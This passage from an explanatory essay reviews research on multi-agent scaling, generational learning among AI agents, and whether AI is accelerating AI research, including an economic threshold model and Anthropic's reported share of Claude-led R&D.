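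Working in a group may help only if the members have a certain level of ability. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that small models consistently failed to benefit from working in groups. With larger models, accuracy fell sharply on reasoning tasks once a group grew past its best size, but fell less on tasks that depended on knowledge.

A single agent can also take over some of a group's work. In *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026), one agent with a library of skills came close to matching a group while using much less computing. The approach stopped working when the library held too many skills that were easy to confuse, though arranging them in a hierarchy helped. Human societies divide labour partly because nobody can learn every trade. An agent that can load whichever skill it needs gets some of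 the benefit of dividing labour without trusting or paying anyone.

A few experiments have looked for a cultural ratchet among artificial agents. In *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024), Jonathan Cook and colleagues trained simple agents in generations, each of which could learn from the previous one as well as on its own. These agents did better than agents with the same total experience in a single lifetime. Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes (2024) had language-model agents play a game in which they could give resources to one another, and passed the most successful players' strategies on to the next generation. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents ended up with much more than groups of GPT-4o agents. Both played by the same rules, so the experiment compares different minds under the same institutions on a small scale, which the Holocene can't provide.

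### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies added no more researchers or chips. They multiply three quantities:

- **The return to research.** This is the growth rate of training efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so it is about 1.
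- **The effect of better AI on research.** Call this x, the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests of AI.
- **The effect of efficiency on AI.** Making training about 2.7 times as efficient adds roughly 6.5 points to the index.

The acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1:

1 × x × 6.5 > 1, so x > 0.15

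Each extra point must therefore make research about 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, from the AI company Anthropic, scores 16 points more than the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them about four times as productive. Compounded over 16 points, that is a gain of 9 per cent per point, less than the required 15 per cent. To reach that, AI would have had to make them roughly ten times as productive.

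The fourfold figure is self-reported and probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 trial by METR, a group that tests AI systems, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, but believed it had made them 20 per cent faster. Technical workers in a 2026 METR survey estimated their gain at 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain would be only about 4 per cent per point.

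On the other hand, an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and again over the last four, the average would still be 9 per cent, but each of the last four points would have added 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

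In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. "Leading" means that the AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. About 30,000 agents ran on the company's main internal platform at any one time, and an automatic monitor checked each action before it took effect. Anthropic reported all of these figures about itself, using internal records such as Slack messages.

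AI can do a larger share of the work without making progress much faster. If those tasks used to take 26 per cent of the researchers' time and Claude now did them instantly, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74), unless AI also sped up the rest. Anthropic has already run into this kind of limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code has become the bottleneck.

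Training can have bottlenecks too. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing, and AI makes one of them a thousand times more efficient but can't improve the other. The total computing needed falls only by about half. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts that may run out. They also think AI could improve quickly at work that computers can check, such as programming and mathematics, but much more slowly at other valuable work.

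Better AI can also bring in money for more chips, which can run more AI researchers. This resembles the loop in Kremer's model, where better technology supports more people, who then have more ideas. A company can add AI researchers much faster than a society can raise children, but it needs land, electricity and permission to build data centres. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 such projects in the United States.
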